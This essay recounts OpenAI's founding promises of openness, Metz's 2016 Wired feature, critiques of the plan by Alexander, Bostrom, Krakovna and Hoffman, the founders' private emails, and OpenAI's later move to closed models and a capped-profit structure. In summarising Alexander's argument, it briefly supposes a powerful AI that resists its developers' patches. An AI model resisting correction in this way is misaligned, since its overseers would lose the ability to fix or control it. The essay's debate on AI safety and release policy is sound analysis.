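# Cade Metz's 2016 Wired feature on OpenAI's openness plan, and how the company was later judged against its founding promises

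## What OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 and 2016, and what the Wired feature recorded

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity rather than for profit, and said they meant to share their research. In 2019 the laboratory took in investors through a capped-profit company, which limited returns to a set multiple of the money invested. Around the same time, it stopped releasing its most capable models. Critics, and one of the founders in a lawsuit, have since cited the founders' early statements. Cade Metz's April 2016 feature for the magazine Wired, "Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free", is an early record of those statements.

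Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, co-chaired the new laboratory with Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups. Ilya Sutskever, a well-known researcher from Google, became research director. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI. The founding team also included seven other engineers and scientists, among them Andrej Karpathy and Wojciech Zaremba. Brockman later wrote on his blog that the idea went back to an August 2015 dinner with Musk, Altman, Sutskever and a few others, after which he and Altman began recruiting.

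Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research together committed $1 billion, though OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. By 2021, according to tax filings, the nonprofit had received about $133 million, a little over an eighth of the pledge. The gap matters because a laboratory that gives its work away depends on donations. In *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, Lashinsky (2015) relayed a Fortune colleague's complaint that the backers were all big names in technology, with no policymakers or consumer advocates among them.

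The founders worried that one company might end up owning advanced AI. Google, Facebook and a few others were hiring many of the leading researchers, and in 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory with similar ambitions. Fortune (2015) noted on launch day that these companies often published their findings, but that commercial interests guided the work. In an interview for *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015), Karpathy said that if you multiply even a 1% chance of a groundbreaking advance over the coming decades by what would follow if a few for-profit companies had a monopoly on the technology, it "starts to sound scary".

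### What a laboratory can share

People who argue about whether OpenAI is "open" often mean different things by the word. A laboratory can publish a paper without releasing the code, or let the public use a model through a website without letting anyone download it. The table lists the main kinds of openness and what the founders wrote about each in the December 2015 announcement.

| What the laboratory shares | What outsiders get | The announcement's wording |
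|---|---|---|
| Papers | A description of methods and results | Researchers "strongly encouraged" to publish |
| Code | Programs to run and change | The same encouragement |
| Patents | Permission to use a protected invention | "(if any) will be shared with the world" |
| Model weights | The trained model itself, to run and modify | Nothing |
| Training details | The data and methods behind a model | Nothing specific |
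| Access | Use of a model, perhaps only through the developer's service | AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", as a belief |
| Benefits | A share in whatever good comes of AI | "value for everyone rather than shareholders", as an aim |

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called "open weights". If the developer keeps them and offers the model only through its own service, whether paid or free, the model is closed, however many people use it. Many commentators call open-weights models "open source", but *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) points out that most such releases leave out the data and source code that went into the model. Releasing weights is also hard to undo. A company can withdraw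 a service from someone who abuses it, but *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) notes that once a model is released, its developer can no longer moderate harmful uses, which discourages some developers from releasing at all.

In December 2015, little of this was in dispute. OpenAI had no models to release or withhold, and "openness" in AI mostly meant papers and software.

### The December 2015 announcement

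Brockman and Sutskever (2015) set out the whole sharing policy in two sentences of *Introducing OpenAI*. In the first, they wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". This committed the laboratory to encouraging publication without requiring it. There was no deadline, and the "or" meant that a researcher could describe a system in a blog post and keep the code private. The encouragement would still have mattered to the researchers it was aimed at. Karpathy told Fan that he had got into trouble for sharing too much while working at companies, and that he really enjoyed the new freedom.

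The wording on patents is firmer, since they "will be shared with the world", but "(if any)" means that the promise applies only if OpenAI files some. A laboratory could keep its methods secret without breaking this promise, as long as it patented nothing. Brockman and Sutskever also gave no licence terms. The journalist Steven Levy, introducing his launch interview with Musk and Altman, *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015), wrote that the patents would be royalty-free. The article also said that OpenAI vowed to make its results public, which is a stronger commitment than encouraging researchers to publish.

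The promise to "freely collaborate with others across many institutions" is the vaguest of the three, and it is hard to imagine what would breach it. In the same sentence, the founders said they expected to work with companies "to research and deploy new technologies". A commercial partnership therefore does not by itself contradict the announcement, and critics of OpenAI's later deals have to object to the terms.

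The founders' line about distributing AI exists in two versions. On OpenAI's website today, it reads that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, published on launch day reads "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words on 12 December. *Should AI Be Open?*, a post of 17 December 2015 on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes the line without "safely", so unless its author trimmed the quotation, somebody at OpenAI changed the text within a week of the launch. The original wording shows that the founders attached a safety condition to wide distribution from the first day, even if they later removed it from the text.

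The announcement was plainest about OpenAI's structure. It stated that OpenAI "is a non-profit" and that its research is "free from financial obligations", and it expressed the belief that "the goal and the structure are right". It did not promise to keep that structure forever, but a donor or new recruit could rely on it as a fact about the organisation, which nobody could do with the statement that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish.

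None of this amounts to a promise to release any model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* gets the founding position about right, saying that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents. Other retellings have been less careful, stating the commitment more firmly than the founders did. As early as April 2016, The Next Web's *Elon Musk's OpenAI wants you to train your AI bots* described "a promise to share its research openly with the world".

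### The argument for spreading AI widely

Altman is partly to blame for the stronger version, because he went well beyond the announcement when he talked to Levy. Asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, he said he expected it would, but that it would be open source and usable by everyone, not just Google. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone", he said, adding that people who adapted the work would not have to share their versions. This is the closest the founders came in public to promising to release models. The word "available" is ambiguous, but a reader who had just heard "open source" would hardly have thought of a paid service.

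Altman and Musk also gave Levy their reasons. They believed that very capable AI was coming, whoever built it, and that it could arrive either as many systems in many hands or as a few systems, perhaps only one. Musk thought that many was probably better, particularly if each AI acted as an extension of some person's will. Levy asked whether Dr. Evil could use OpenAI's work as well, and Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and he expected that a great many AIs would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

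If safety comes from a balance among many AIs, then as many people as possible should have AI. Musk told Levy that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have an "AI superpower", a remark that The Kurzweil Library reproduced in *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*. Altman argued that a nonprofit was the natural body to distribute AI this widely because it had no shareholders to enrich.

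The argument works only if the many AIs are roughly equal in strength, since a thousand weak systems may do nothing against one strong one, and only if defence is about as easy as attack, which is true of some technologies and not of others. It also assumes that the people who hold these systems can control them. Altman allowed for an AI that "goes off the rails", but he treated it as a danger of having only one AI.

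Musk and Altman defended wide access to AI, which does not necessarily require publishing papers and code. Publishing was the obvious route in 2015, but a company that let everybody use its model over the internet could also claim to be spreading AI. The reply is that such a company can change its prices or cut people off, so it remains the single powerful owner the founders feared. On that reading, their reasoning favours open weights over mere access. They never spelled this out, and both sides of the later dispute can find support in what they did say.

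Karpathy's interview, which Fan conducted within days of the launch, is more cautious than Altman's. Fan said that the big companies were already giving technology away: Google had released TensorFlow, a software library for building learning systems, and Facebook had done something similar with Torch. Karpathy replied that Torch was several years old and Facebook had only committed to improving it. He called both "tiny specks" of what these companies did, because they were tools for doing research, not results that others could build on. He granted that industrial laboratories had recently been good at publishing results, partly because so many of their staff came from universities. But he said that much of their work stayed secret and that companies had no strong incentive to share it, whereas OpenAI encouraged sharing.

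Fan then asked what would happen if OpenAI found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence. Karpathy, a founding member, compared the case to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, whose potential for harm had just led scientists to hold a conference on how to proceed. "We'd have to talk about it", he said. He added that OpenAI was "not obligated to share everything" and that its name was a misnomer in that sense, though the spirit of the place was to share by default. His answer conflicted with Altman's statement that same month that any of the work would be available to everyone.

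### Metz's feature and OpenAI Gym

Metz's article appeared four months later, prompted by OpenAI's release of a free toolkit named OpenAI Gym on 27 April 2016. This account of the article is second-hand, based on later works that cite it.

Gym was a toolkit for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. OpenAI said researchers had trouble comparing results because existing collections of test problems had too little variety, and because small differences in how two papers set up a task could drastically change its difficulty. Gym offered a common set of tasks, including simple control problems, arithmetic on long numbers, Atari video games, Go on a small board and simulated robots. Each task had a version number, so that scores on the same version were comparable. OpenAI's staff had built Gym for their own research and now made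 it available to everyone, with a website where people could upload and reproduce one another's results. But the robot tasks ran on MuJoCo, a proprietary simulator for which users needed a licence or a free trial.

Gym was OpenAI's first public software, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, but The Next Web was slightly wrong to call it OpenAI's first step towards its promise of sharing research. The timeline lists a technique for speeding up the training of neural networks, published two months earlier, in February 2016. By Karpathy's distinction, Gym is a tool that helps others do research, like TensorFlow and Torch. It was useful, but a profit-seeking company might well have released it too.

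A reference article on OpenAI's history repeatedly cites the Wired feature, mostly for its account of recruitment. According to that article, Brockman met Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and drew up a list of the best researchers in the field. Nine of them became OpenAI's first employees in December 2015. OpenAI paid them less than the large technology companies would have and didn't offer the usual stock options. Zaremba turned down offers that struck him as close to crazy, at two to three times what he considered his market value. A Google researcher was willing to leave for OpenAI partly because of the people there, and to a very large extent because of the mission.

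The people recalling this had just made the choice and had good reason to describe it as noble. But the pay gap, at least, is also supported by *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' private emails. In it, Brockman gives the founding team's salary as $275,000, plus a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups, and mentions that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. The OpenAI salary was high for a nonprofit, but accepting it over an offer like Facebook's meant a large financial sacrifice. So the founding promises were, among other things, part of what OpenAI offered in place of money.

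According to the same collection, on 21 March 2016 Brockman checked with Musk about his answers to a Wired fact-checker, who wanted to know whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman does not name Metz, but given the date, the article was probably this feature.

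## Early objections to the plan, and what the founders wrote in private

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published a long attack on the idea of giving advanced AI away, and other critics followed over the next year and a half. Most of them shared the founders' worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, but thought OpenAI had chosen a bad way to deal with it. The founders discussed Alexander's argument privately within weeks, but the public did not see what they wrote until 2024.

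### Slow progress and hard takeoff

Musk and Altman had argued that many AIs, controlled by many people, would keep one another in check. Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* that this depends on how fast AI improves and how easy it is to control.

If AI passes gradually from below human ability to above it, many developers will have systems of roughly equal strength and time to adjust them until they behave well. The important question is then who owns the systems, and Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense in this case. If the research is public, no company can gain too much power by being the only one to have AI.

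The other case is a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from modest to far-beyond-human AI that leaves little time to correct mistakes. Alexander gave two reasons to expect one. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only some tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He also suspected that the hard part of designing a mind lies well below the human level, so researchers who could build something as clever as a cow might get the rest of the way mostly by simulating more neurons. In a hard takeoff, giving everyone an AI would be pointless, because soon after the first useful one appeared nobody would control any of them.

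Control is difficult because computers do what their programmers tell them, which is often not what the programmers meant. When Google Maps directs somebody over a cliff, Google patches the program, but a system more powerful than its makers might resist the patch. Its developer therefore has to test it thoroughly while it is still weak. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he will win any fair race. Dr. Good hopes that the best researchers will see the danger and join the careful side, but the advantage of having them disappears if Dr. Good publishes the unfinished design online, where Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on.

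The argument from evolution is the weaker one. The pace of natural selection is weak evidence about engineering, and simulating ten times as many neurons takes a lot more hardware. But the argument about the race between the two doctors holds if careful testing takes longer than the lead the careful developer would otherwise have had, even if takeoff takes longer than a few weeks.

Alexander also considered the founders' fear of concentrated power and found no version of it that justified the risk. He pointed out that Microsoft once dominated computing and terrified people, but Apple and Google overtook it. Governments can also break up a company that grows too strong. An AI could help its owner overpower a government only if it improved too quickly for the government to respond, as in a hard takeoff. If such an AI also stayed obedient, Dr. Evil would be a real threat, and that would be a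 reason not to give him the research. Alexander thought even Google taking over the world would be much better than extinction.

But he compared how bad the outcomes are and said little about how likely they are. Someone who thinks a takeover by one company is far more likely than a hard takeoff could accept everything he wrote about the latter and still side with OpenAI. He also relied heavily on governments noticing in time.

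### How sharing can tighten a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished kinds of openness that Alexander had mostly treated as one. Alexander had drawn on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, and they depend on what a developer shares and when.

| What the developer shares | Near term | Long term |
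|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good, because useful techniques spread sooner | Probably bad, because the race becomes closer |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good | Good, unless they give away too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may hurry |
| Values, goals and governance | Good | Good, because rivals have less to fear from losing |

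The long-term column assumes that future generations count as much as people alive now. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive now has a reason to want superintelligence sooner, and publishing research probably speeds its arrival.

Bostrom objects that sharing science and code removes most of the differences between competitors. If everybody has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more groups end up close to the front. Suppose the last piece of safety work takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the AI is finished. A laboratory with a year's lead can pause to do it and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would lose first place. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will go ahead without the safeguards. The same problem arises if safety makes the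 AI perform worse. In Bostrom's example, the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, and only a developer far ahead of the others could accept that.

He took the founders' motive seriously. He quoted Musk's remark about nobody having an AI superpower, and agreed that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. But he doubted that having many AIs would keep people safe. If many laboratories build on the same published code, their systems may all contain the same flaw and fail together. He also pointed out that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species that lived alongside them.

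Publishing algorithms does not give individuals power if hardware is what limits progress. The advantage then goes to whoever owns the most computers, mostly people who are already rich or in government. If ideas are the limit, openness does help small groups, and Bostrom offered a simple model of why. In his model, building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years finds a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−ry), and all of them with probability *p*^k. A team of *n* people finds each idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−rny), so it is (*q*/*p*)^k times as likely to succeed as someone working alone.

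If *ry* is 0.1, a team of ten is about 6.6 times as likely as one person to find a single idea, but about 13,000 times as likely to find five. When laboratories keep everything secret, each has to find all the ideas itself, which gives the big ones an enormous advantage. When everyone publishes, a newcomer may need to find only the last idea. If enough hardware already exists to turn that idea into a superintelligence, openness makes it more likely that a small group takes control of the future, the outcome Musk had hoped to prevent.

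Bostrom saw a way for a project to get some of the benefits of openness without the drawbacks, by starting open and closing later. Work published long before superintelligence will probably have spread by then anyway. But if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its present openness gives outsiders little reason to trust that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

### A compromise, and a harsher charge

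Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wanted a middle position between complete secrecy and complete openness, which both seemed really bad to her. She thought the fears of concentrated power and of misuse were both reasonable. Following Bostrom, she favoured openness about strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. For technical information, she distinguished papers and data from code. Papers and data matter more to other researchers than code does, and are less dangerous, because it's hard to reconstruct a working system from a paper. Releasing all the code for an AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, would let anyone with enough computing power run it.

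Krakovna's most original suggestion was to publish the code for a system's objective but withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check whose values the developer had built in. This answers only part of the founders' worry, because people could inspect a powerful AI's objective but still wouldn't have a powerful AI of their own. It also works better for some systems than for others. A language model's initial training objective is usually to predict the next piece of text, which reveals very little about how the finished model will treat anyone. Krakovna wanted the leading companies to agree on guidelines for what to share, though she admitted that outsiders would struggle to check compliance.

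Ben Hoffman was less conciliatory. His 2017 post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* objected to OpenAI's existence as well as its publications. He argued that DeepMind used to have a comfortable lead and could have slowed down if it came close to building something dangerous. With OpenAI as a credible rival, each laboratory had a reason to skip safety work for fear that the other would finish first. He added that by publishing its results, OpenAI was helping to create more competitors, some of whom might care less about safety than either laboratory.

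Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory's work had much to do with superintelligence. If so, sharing it was a public service, but OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from groups that worked on the long-run problem. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker concerned with AI risk, had just recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. According to Hoffman, that was more than its recent grants to four AI safety organisations combined.

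The founders would have rejected his starting point, because DeepMind was the company they feared. Musk told Brockman in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) reported that Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher, later called most of what the founders wrote about the laboratory "absolute rubbish". De Freitas was defending his old employer and Musk was describing a competitor, so neither account is very reliable.

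Hoffman claimed that a rival makes DeepMind more dangerous, no matter how dangerous it was before. That is true of accidents caused by haste, but a rival might make DeepMind less likely to build a working AI and use it to rule. The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different disasters. The founders' emails do support Hoffman on the narrower charge that OpenAI set out to race. When Altman first proposed the project to Musk, in May 2015, he wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

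### The January 2016 email

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a SpaceX rocket. Hassabis also wrote that open-sourcing AI was no cure for the safety problem and might be very dangerous, linked to Alexander's post, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. His name was redacted in the first published versions of the email, but Internal Tech Emails (2026), a newsletter that reprints court documents, later published a copy that showed it. Hassabis had a stake in the matter, since Altman had heard on OpenAI's launch day that DeepMind was preparing massive counteroffers to its recruits.

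Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever replied at 9:06 that morning and did not dispute Alexander's reasoning. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

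Musk replied at 9:11 with one word: "Yup". This was almost four months before Metz's feature appeared.

OpenAI (2024) published the email on 5 March in a post answering Musk's lawsuit, presenting it as proof that Musk had never understood the mission to include open-sourcing AGI. The main text of the post ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment. Fortune (2024) reported the next day that Musk had agreed to not always sharing the science. His one-word reply is weak evidence of that, since he sent it five minutes after a message that made several claims, but he also approved a clearer statement of the same policy in March 2016.

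In his draft answer to Wired's fact-checker, Brockman wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would give away all the benefits in any case. Musk replied, "Sounds good".

### Recruiting device or temporary policy

TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* (2024) cynically concluded from Sutskever's email that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Recruitment is the only reason Sutskever gave for sharing everything, and it was a good one. Bostrom observed that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because it builds their reputations, so a laboratory that wants the best researchers has a self-interested reason to be open. While drafting the launch announcement,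 Brockman told Musk it was "mostly important that our messaging appeals to the research community", or at least to the part of it they wanted to hire. Three days before the launch, Musk said more bluntly that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

But he was talking about the announcement as a whole, and people often advertise things they believe in. In private, too, the founders wrote as if they wanted AI widely spread. Altman told Musk in June 2015, months before there was anyone to recruit, that the distributed version of the future seemed the safest. They seem to have been less committed to the idea that spreading AI meant publishing all the research behind it.

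The other possibility is that the founders always meant to share research for a while and then stop, and explained this badly. The emails from before the launch are better evidence here than Sutskever's, because nobody wrote them in reply to a critic. In the same June message, Altman proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed. On 20 November Altman went further, writing that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), published in December 2024, reproduces the email. Alexander ended his post by hoping that OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had planned one four weeks earlier, but the email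 doesn't show that OpenAI adopted it.

This second reading fits the emails better, and it wasn't a complete secret. Within days of the launch, Karpathy had told an interviewer that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything, and Brockman was ready to tell Wired much the same. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with the launch message about distributing AI broadly, but by March 2017 it found that OpenAI's more recent statements allowed for keeping some breakthroughs secure. This was a friendly assessment, since Open Philanthropy had OpenAI's staff review the page before publication and its director was about to join OpenAI's board.

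Still, Altman did worse than explain the plan poorly. Three weeks after proposing that the board should be able to block a release, he told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. He may have been speaking loosely, but the error made OpenAI more attractive to the researchers it was trying to hire. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer told jurors that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That may well be true of Musk, who had seen the emails, but Levy's readers had only Altman's statement to rely on.

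The founders also didn't specify when OpenAI would stop sharing its research. Sutskever wrote "as we get closer" and Brockman "longer-term", but neither named a capability or test that would mark the point. Bostrom's doubt about reversible openness applies here, since anyone relying on the founders' promise would have had to trust them to pick the moment honestly. In these emails from 2015 and early 2016, the reason they gave for withholding research was always that a technology might be dangerous, and none of them suggested doing so to protect OpenAI's income.

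## How OpenAI closed its models and took investors, 2018 to 2023

In 2018, OpenAI first told the public to expect less published research. It wrote in its Charter, a short statement of principles, that it still published most of its work, but that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Sutskever had described much the same plan in his private January 2016 email, although the Charter does not mention recruitment.

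The Charter also changed what OpenAI proposed to distribute. In 2015 the founders had written about distributing AI itself as broadly as possible. In the Charter, under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed to using its influence over AGI for the benefit of all, which a laboratory could do without sharing any of its models.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI set no such condition for withholding research. It gave only safety and security as reasons to withhold it, so readers at the time had no warning that OpenAI might also keep research secret to stay ahead of competitors.

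The table lists what OpenAI shared and withheld when it announced three of its later language models.

| Model | Shared at first | Withheld at first | Reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper, a much smaller model, code for running it | Full weights, training code, dataset | Misuse |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | Paper, access for approved customers | Weights | Revenue, the cost of running the model, misuse |
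| GPT-4, March 2023 | Test results, a report on risks, paid access | Weights, model size, hardware, computing power used, data, training method | Competition and safety |

### GPT-2 as a rehearsal

OpenAI made the code and weights of its first large language model, GPT-1, freely available, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as GPT-1. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more.

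In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. It quoted the Charter's clause on publishing and said it wasn't sure that withholding the model was the right decision. It also admitted that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, so withholding it would only limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss what to do.

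Critics at the time argued mostly about the consequences of releasing GPT-2 and the quality of OpenAI's evidence. EFF, a digital-rights group, took no side on the release, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, argued for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) because he thought that side had received little thoughtful attention, though he didn't claim to know the right answer. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published essays on both sides, including *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. The opposing essay, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

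Brockman gave a different kind of reason at a conference in 2019. According to VentureBeat, he said that later models would be capable of both great good and great harm, and that "you really need to have a dry run". OpenAI wanted the field to have a norm for not sharing before it built something that could do serious damage. On this view, whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous hardly matters. The position is reasonable, but it means that no later finding about GPT-2 could show that the decision to withhold it was a mistake.

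If OpenAI wanted to establish a norm, it had some early success. In a follow-up six months later, it listed other groups that had held back similar large models. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back GROVER, and the start-up Hugging Face had done the same with its own work after discussing the ethics of release.

Meanwhile OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version of 117 million parameters, then larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Before releasing the full model, OpenAI had results from researchers at Cornell University, who had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest, already public, scored 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International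 Studies had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The lack of misuse doesn't settle who was right in February, because the model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The episode does show that OpenAI could withhold a model for a stated safety reason, look for evidence of misuse, and then release the weights.

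### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI (2019) introduced OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors and now employed most of its staff. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that OpenAI would have to spend billions of dollars in the coming years on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. They said no existing legal structure let them raise that much money and still serve the mission. Sutskever wrote on Reddit, in a comment that TechCrunch quoted the same day, that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment".

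As a nonprofit, OpenAI could not offer investors a share of the profits in return for large sums, or employees a stake in the company in return for lower salaries. Its budget was also small compared with its competitors'. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, when DeepMind's total expenses were $442 million. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019), the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn wrote that many corporate laboratories belonged to companies with their own cloud businesses and did not have to pay market rates for computing. He also wrote that OpenAI needed more money even with a $1 billion endowment, but most of that money, which donors had pledged in 2015, never arrived.

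These figures are good evidence that a nonprofit living on donations could not keep up with Google, but they don't show that OpenAI had to keep up. The founders had already decided that it did, writing in the Charter that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anyone who agreed with Ben Hoffman that a second competitor made the race more dangerous would have seen the need for billions of dollars as a reason to stop.

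The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and only members without a stake could vote on decisions, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake.

The cap limited the first investors' earnings to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invests $10 million can receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earns $1.5 billion, the nonprofit gets $500 million, or a third. If it earns $50 billion, the nonprofit gets $49 billion, or 98%.

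So the nonprofit would get nearly everything if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders imagined, but nothing from that stake if OpenAI became merely a very successful company. The founders expected the larger success, writing that AGI would create orders of magnitude more value than OpenAI would owe to investors and staff. TechCrunch reported a complaint that the profits were "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have worked as well. With a tenfold cap, the nonprofit would have started to receive money from the same $10 million stake once the stake had earned $100 million. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020), first written a month after GPT-2, the AI researcher Alex Irpan put a hundredfold return within the range of returns from early investing.

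OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected the caps to be lower in later rounds. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, but OpenAI would not tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was, so outsiders could not do this calculation for that investment.

TechCrunch judged the change against the 2015 announcement, in which the founders said they wanted to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and remarked that this left little room for interpretation. The criticism is fair, because the founders had given the nonprofit structure as a reason to trust their research, and the change made that reason much weaker. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) judged OpenAI by the mission of a nonprofit and asked what became of its good intentions once it had changed sectors "willy-nilly". That was a little harsh, since the nonprofit still existed and its board was in charge.

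Some researchers argued that the switch contradicted OpenAI's claim to be "democratizing" AI. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, didn't see the 2019 switch as a betrayal because he rejected the founding promise itself. He told Kahn that anyone who ever believed Musk and Altman were forming a nonprofit for the good of mankind had been fooling themselves. Whether the other researchers were right depends on what "democratizing" means. Investors' money could help OpenAI offer AI to many more people, but it gave those people no say over the technology, while Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board.

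Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman saw no conflict with the founding philosophy. He told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. This is consistent with the 2015 announcement, in which the founders expected to work with companies. But OpenAI now relied on income from such deals to fund its research, so it had more to lose by refusing one.

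### GPT-3 as a service

When Brockman and Sutskever announced the capped-profit company, they wrote that OpenAI was working only on new technology, not commercial products. They hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. OpenAI launched a commercial product fifteen months after the announcement.

The product was an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to send requests to another. A customer's program sent text to OpenAI's computers, which ran GPT-3 and returned a continuation, so the customer never held the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the model itself. Selling access helped pay for research, including safety research. The models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights, whereas an API would make the models accessible to small companies. And OpenAI could cut off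 a customer who misused the API, which it could not do after releasing the weights.

The third reason is strong, and OpenAI acted on it by reviewing each application before it went live and refusing those it judged too risky. The second is a good argument for offering a service, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept the weights private. OpenAI could have offered the service and also released the weights, which would have let universities and companies with enough hardware run or study GPT-3 without asking permission. The first reason does explain it, because a company that gives away its weights has to compete with anyone who can run them more cheaply. In their emails of 2015 and early 2016, the founders had given danger as the only reason for withholding research, whereas OpenAI listed revenue first in 2020.

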